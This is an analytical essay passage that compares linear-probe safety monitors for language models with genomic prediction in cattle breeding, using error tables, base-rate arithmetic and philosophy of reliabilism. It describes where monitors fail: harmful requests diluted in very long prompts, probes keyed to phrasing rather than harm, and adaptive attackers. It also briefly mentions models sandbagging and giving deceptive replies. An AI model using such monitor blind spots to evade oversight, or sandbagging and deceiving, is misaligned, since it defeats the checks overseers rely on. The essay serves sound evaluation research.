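Kramár and colleagues trained their main probes on short prompts and conversations of several turns, then tested them on other kinds of input. The table compares an ordinary linear probe, which averages its score over all tokens, with the design they selected for further study and with Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier.

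| Test inputs | Averaging linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on legitimate security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| False alarms on very long coding requests | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Misses on short harmful requests | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Misses on harmful conversations | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
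| Misses on harmful requests in very long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |

The harmless long prompts contained more than 900,000 tokens on average. A 100-token request is only one part in 9,000 of a prompt that long, so averaging over the whole prompt hides the request, just as averaging over a long reply hides a short lie.

The selected probe instead looks for the most suspicious short passage. A small neural network first transforms each token's activations. The probe then calculates a weighted average over every window of ten tokens and takes the highest:

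S = maxₜ (Σαⱼvⱼ/Σαⱼ)

where the sums run over the ten tokens ending at t, vⱼ is a token's score and αⱼ is the weight the probe gives it. (The full design combines ten sets of scores and weights.) A harmful passage then counts equally in a short prompt and a long one.

Taking a maximum creates a different problem, because a longer prompt has more chances to produce a high score by accident. If each window independently had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, a harmless prompt with 900,000 windows would have a 59% chance of triggering at least one. One linear probe in the study used the maximum of a running average. It missed 1.73% of harmful long prompts but flagged 13.55% of harmless long ones and 75.41% of harmless conversations about security.

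Training on long prompts also works. A probe that weights tokens over the whole prompt missed 87.88% of harmful long prompts when trained only on short prompts and 1.34% when its training data included long ones. Training with the long prompts took 22 times as much compute.

Kramár and colleagues used separate validation data to set each probe's threshold and to choose among 100 versions of it with different random starting weights. The validation data contained no long prompts, so a developer could not have discovered the 99% miss rate from them. The version chosen on the validation data also often did much worse on the test data than another version.

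### Passing the doubtful cases to a larger model

In a cascade, the probe decides the clear cases, and the language model decides those where the probe's score falls between two thresholds. Kramár and colleagues report that such a cascade had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. In their main comparison, the probe passed about 8% of cases to the language model. Passing on many more made the results worse, so the probe apparently added information as well as saving money.

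The error in these comparisons is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The weights reflect a judgement about how serious each mistake is, so a developer with different priorities might choose another probe. Most of the cascades have overlapping error bars, so their exact order is uncertain, although the selected probe's advantage over the linear probes is well supported.

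The evidence has two larger gaps. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little against people who adapt their requests to get past a monitor. They also had to construct many of the test inputs. The long prompts combine real requests with code that Gemini recalled, and the harmful conversations are synthetic. The results show how the probes handle these constructed inputs, which may differ from what attackers send.

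### Harmful meaning or familiar phrasing

A probe can score well on a test by detecting something other than what it was meant to detect. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) fitted simple classifiers to the activations of seven open models, using harmful requests from one dataset and harmless ones from another. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out requests from the same datasets, but ranged from 0% to 43% on harmful requests from two other datasets.

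They then tried a classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases, not the activations. Its accuracy on the original datasets was between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%. A probe could therefore have done well on the original test by recognising vocabulary rather than harm, though this doesn't prove that the probes did so.

Wang and colleagues tested what the probes responded to by having GPT-4o rewrite the harmful requests into harmless ones with the same grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". In the three models tested this way, the probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the rewritten requests. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless requests in a different style, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill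 a Python process (stop a running program).

Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn patterns of instruction and trigger words instead of harmfulness. The rewriting experiment is good evidence of this for the probes they trained, but weaker evidence about probes in general, because their harmless training examples came from ordinary collections of instructions and questions. Such data doesn't penalise a probe for treating an alarming phrase as harmful. Kramár and colleagues included legitimate security questions in their training data, and their selected probe flagged only 6.71% of them. The two papers' figures aren't directly comparable because the datasets differ, but they suggest that the choice of harmless examples matters a great deal.

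The drop in accuracy to zero may also exaggerate what the probes lost, because a threshold set on one dataset can fail on another even if the probe still ranks the examples well. A developer could then move the threshold, but would need labelled examples from the new dataset to know where to put it.

### Choosing bulls and raising alarms

The accuracy a user needs depends on the decision. Balding (2016), in *Introduction to Genomic Prediction*, notes that a gain of a few per cent can be worth a lot to a breeder, while many decisions about a person's health require very high accuracy.

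A breeder who picks the top 10% of bulls by predicted breeding value can expect their true breeding values to exceed the average by

gain = 1.755 × accuracy × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of true breeding values. The number 1.755 is the average of the top tenth of a normal distribution, in standard deviations. At the 50% reliability of the Holstein test, accuracy is 0.71 and the gain is 1.24σ. At the 27% of parent average, it is 0.91σ. If σ were 500 kg of milk, the markers would raise the bulls' advantage from 456 to 620 kg, and their daughters would get half of that.

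Many of the individual predictions would still be poor. At a reliability of 50%, the typical error in a bull's predicted breeding value is 0.71σ, and 5% of the selected bulls are actually worse than the average candidate. The breeder can tolerate this because the errors partly cancel. Over 100 selected bulls, the typical error of the average is only 0.07σ if the errors are independent. (Errors that the bulls share, for example because they come from the same overrated family, don't cancel.)

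A monitor benefits much less from averaging. Suppose it screens a million cases, 100 of them bad, and catches 95% of the bad ones with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Bad cases | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless cases | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct. Balding gives the general formula for this share, the positive predictive value:

PPV = (prior odds × true positive rate)/(prior odds × true positive rate + false positive rate)

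The prior odds are 100 to 999,900, or about 0.0001, so the PPV is 0.000095/(0.000095 + 0.01), or 0.9%. If half of the cases were bad, as in many test datasets, 99% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

The problem doesn't show up in the AUROC. If the scores for bad and harmless cases were normally distributed with equal spread, this monitor would have an AUROC of about 0.998. Balding warns that AUROC mostly reflects performance at false-alarm rates too high to be of practical interest.

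A second check on the flagged cases removes most of the false alarms. If a reviewer also catches 95% of the bad cases and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones, and its mistakes are independent of the probe's, about 90 real cases and 100 false alarms remain, so nearly half of the alarms are correct. But the monitor now misses 10 bad cases instead of 5, and handling 99.99% of cases correctly doesn't make up for the harm that one of those 10 might do.

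Showing that false alarms are rare enough also takes many tests. For half of the first monitor's alarms to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.0095%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, a developer would need roughly 32,000 harmless cases without a false alarm, which ordinary traffic can supply. Showing that the miss rate is below 5% takes only about 60 bad cases without a miss, but they have to resemble the bad cases that will occur in use, and such cases are much harder to find.

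### Reliability as a reason for trust

Philosophers have debated whether a good track record is enough to justify relying on a calculation that nobody can follow. The debate began with computer simulations. Paul Humphreys argued that no person can examine and justify every step of a simulation the way a mathematician can for a proof. Durán describes this limit as the basis of what philosophers call epistemic opacity.

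Durán and Formanek (2018) reply in *Grounds for Trust* that someone is justified in believing a result if the process behind it usually gives correct results, even if they don't follow the steps. They call this view computational reliabilism. Evidence that a process is reliable can include tests against measurements, results that hold up when the assumptions change, a history of successes and failures, and the judgement of experts. Durán later extended the view to algorithms in general and contrasted it with transparency, which looks for the justification inside the algorithm.

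*Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) makes the same case for medical AI. The philosopher Alex John London made a similar argument in 2019, noting that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Interbull's test fits this view well, because a country can pass it without identifying any genes.

Suppose a face-recognition program nearly always identifies the right suspect but once identifies an innocent person. Humphreys held that one such error could be reason to stop calling the program reliable, however good its average. Durán defends reliabilism against this objection. The example does show that an error rate isn't enough to decide whether to rely on a predictor, because the seriousness of each error matters too. A breeder can accept that 5% of the selected bulls are below average, while a developer may not accept five missed cases in a million.

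Another reply to the reliabilists is that a predictor's record covers only conditions like those in which it was collected. The averaging probe had a tolerable record on short prompts but missed almost everything on long ones. A reliabilist can reply that the probe was reliable only for short prompts, but the user then has to judge which differences between old and new conditions matter, and past successes don't settle that.

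Understanding a predictor helps with this judgement, even when that understanding falls well short of a mechanism. Anyone who knew that the probe averaged over tokens could have predicted its failure on long prompts without knowing how Gemini represents a cyberattack. Breeders can expect a Holstein predictor to do badly in Jerseys because they know how linkage disequilibrium arises, even if they haven't found the causal variants. But knowing the formula wouldn't have revealed that some probes responded to phrasing. Wang and colleagues had to experiment on the inputs to find that out.

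Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that an opaque AI system can't be trusted in the sense that widely accepted accounts of science require. On those accounts, scientists who depend on work they can't check need to trust the people who did it, and this trust requires someone who can answer for mistakes. Scientists can still rely on a predictor with a good record, but the people who test it become more important. Interbull can refuse a country's evaluation, whereas a developer that tests its own monitor has no equivalent check unless it lets outsiders examine the results.

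### What the user wants to do with the score

The case for reliability is strongest if prediction is the only aim. Serpico (2023) argues in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* that users of human polygenic scores also want to prevent and treat disease, and that even nearly perfect predictions wouldn't be enough for a doctor to know what to do. To prevent obesity in someone with a high score, for example, the doctor would need to know which features of that person's environment interact with their genes.

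Serpico judges a model's simplifications by whether they matter for its purpose. Treating every marker's effect as additive may be harmless when a score is used to rank people by risk but misleading when the same score is used to guide treatment.

Serpico also mentions the view that causes may not matter in animal breeding, which Valente and colleagues' disease example contradicts. His example of embryo selection shows another risk. According to a study he cites, choosing embryos with higher scores for educational attainment would raise the risk of bipolar disorder from 1% to 1.16%. Testing how well the score predicts education would not reveal this side effect.

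As a monitor, a probe that reliably flags deceptive replies could be useful for deciding which ones a person should read. But a developer could not learn from it how to train the model to stop deceiving, or whether a model that no longer triggers the probe has stopped.

### Daughters' records and staged examples

The records for genomic breeding values and linear probes differ most in the outcome data available to check predictions. Dairy farmers measure milk because they sell it, and a popular bull may have thousands of daughters, so breeders get a large, fairly independent test of every generation's predictions.

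A monitor's users can investigate its alarms, but they rarely find out what it missed, because a harmful request or deceptive reply that it passes usually looks like all the others. Researchers therefore test monitors on staged examples, whose labels can be wrong. Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity experts label their short requests and still suspect that labelling errors account for some of the apparent mistakes.

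The lack of outcomes also makes probes harder to refit. Yoo and Skapars's role-play probe did poorly on sandbagging, but a probe trained on examples of sandbagging reached an AUROC of 0.869. Breeders get the equivalent of those examples with every new set of daughters' records. A developer would first have to discover that the model was sandbagging and collect labelled cases of it.

The two fields also differ in how quickly the thing being predicted changes. Cattle take more than two years to produce a new generation, which gives breeders time to update a predictor before it loses much accuracy. A developer can retrain a language model at any time, and an entirely new model needs a new probe because the old probe's weights were fitted to the previous model's activations.

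In both fields, the track record is evidence about a method. Interbull tests predictions made from old data, while breeders use new predictions that daughters' records have not yet confirmed. Breeders can reasonably expect similar accuracy because the population, the traits and the calculation have changed little in four years. Google's tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash likewise support its method of building probes, but a developer who applies that method to another model has less reason to expect the same error rates and would need to measure them again.
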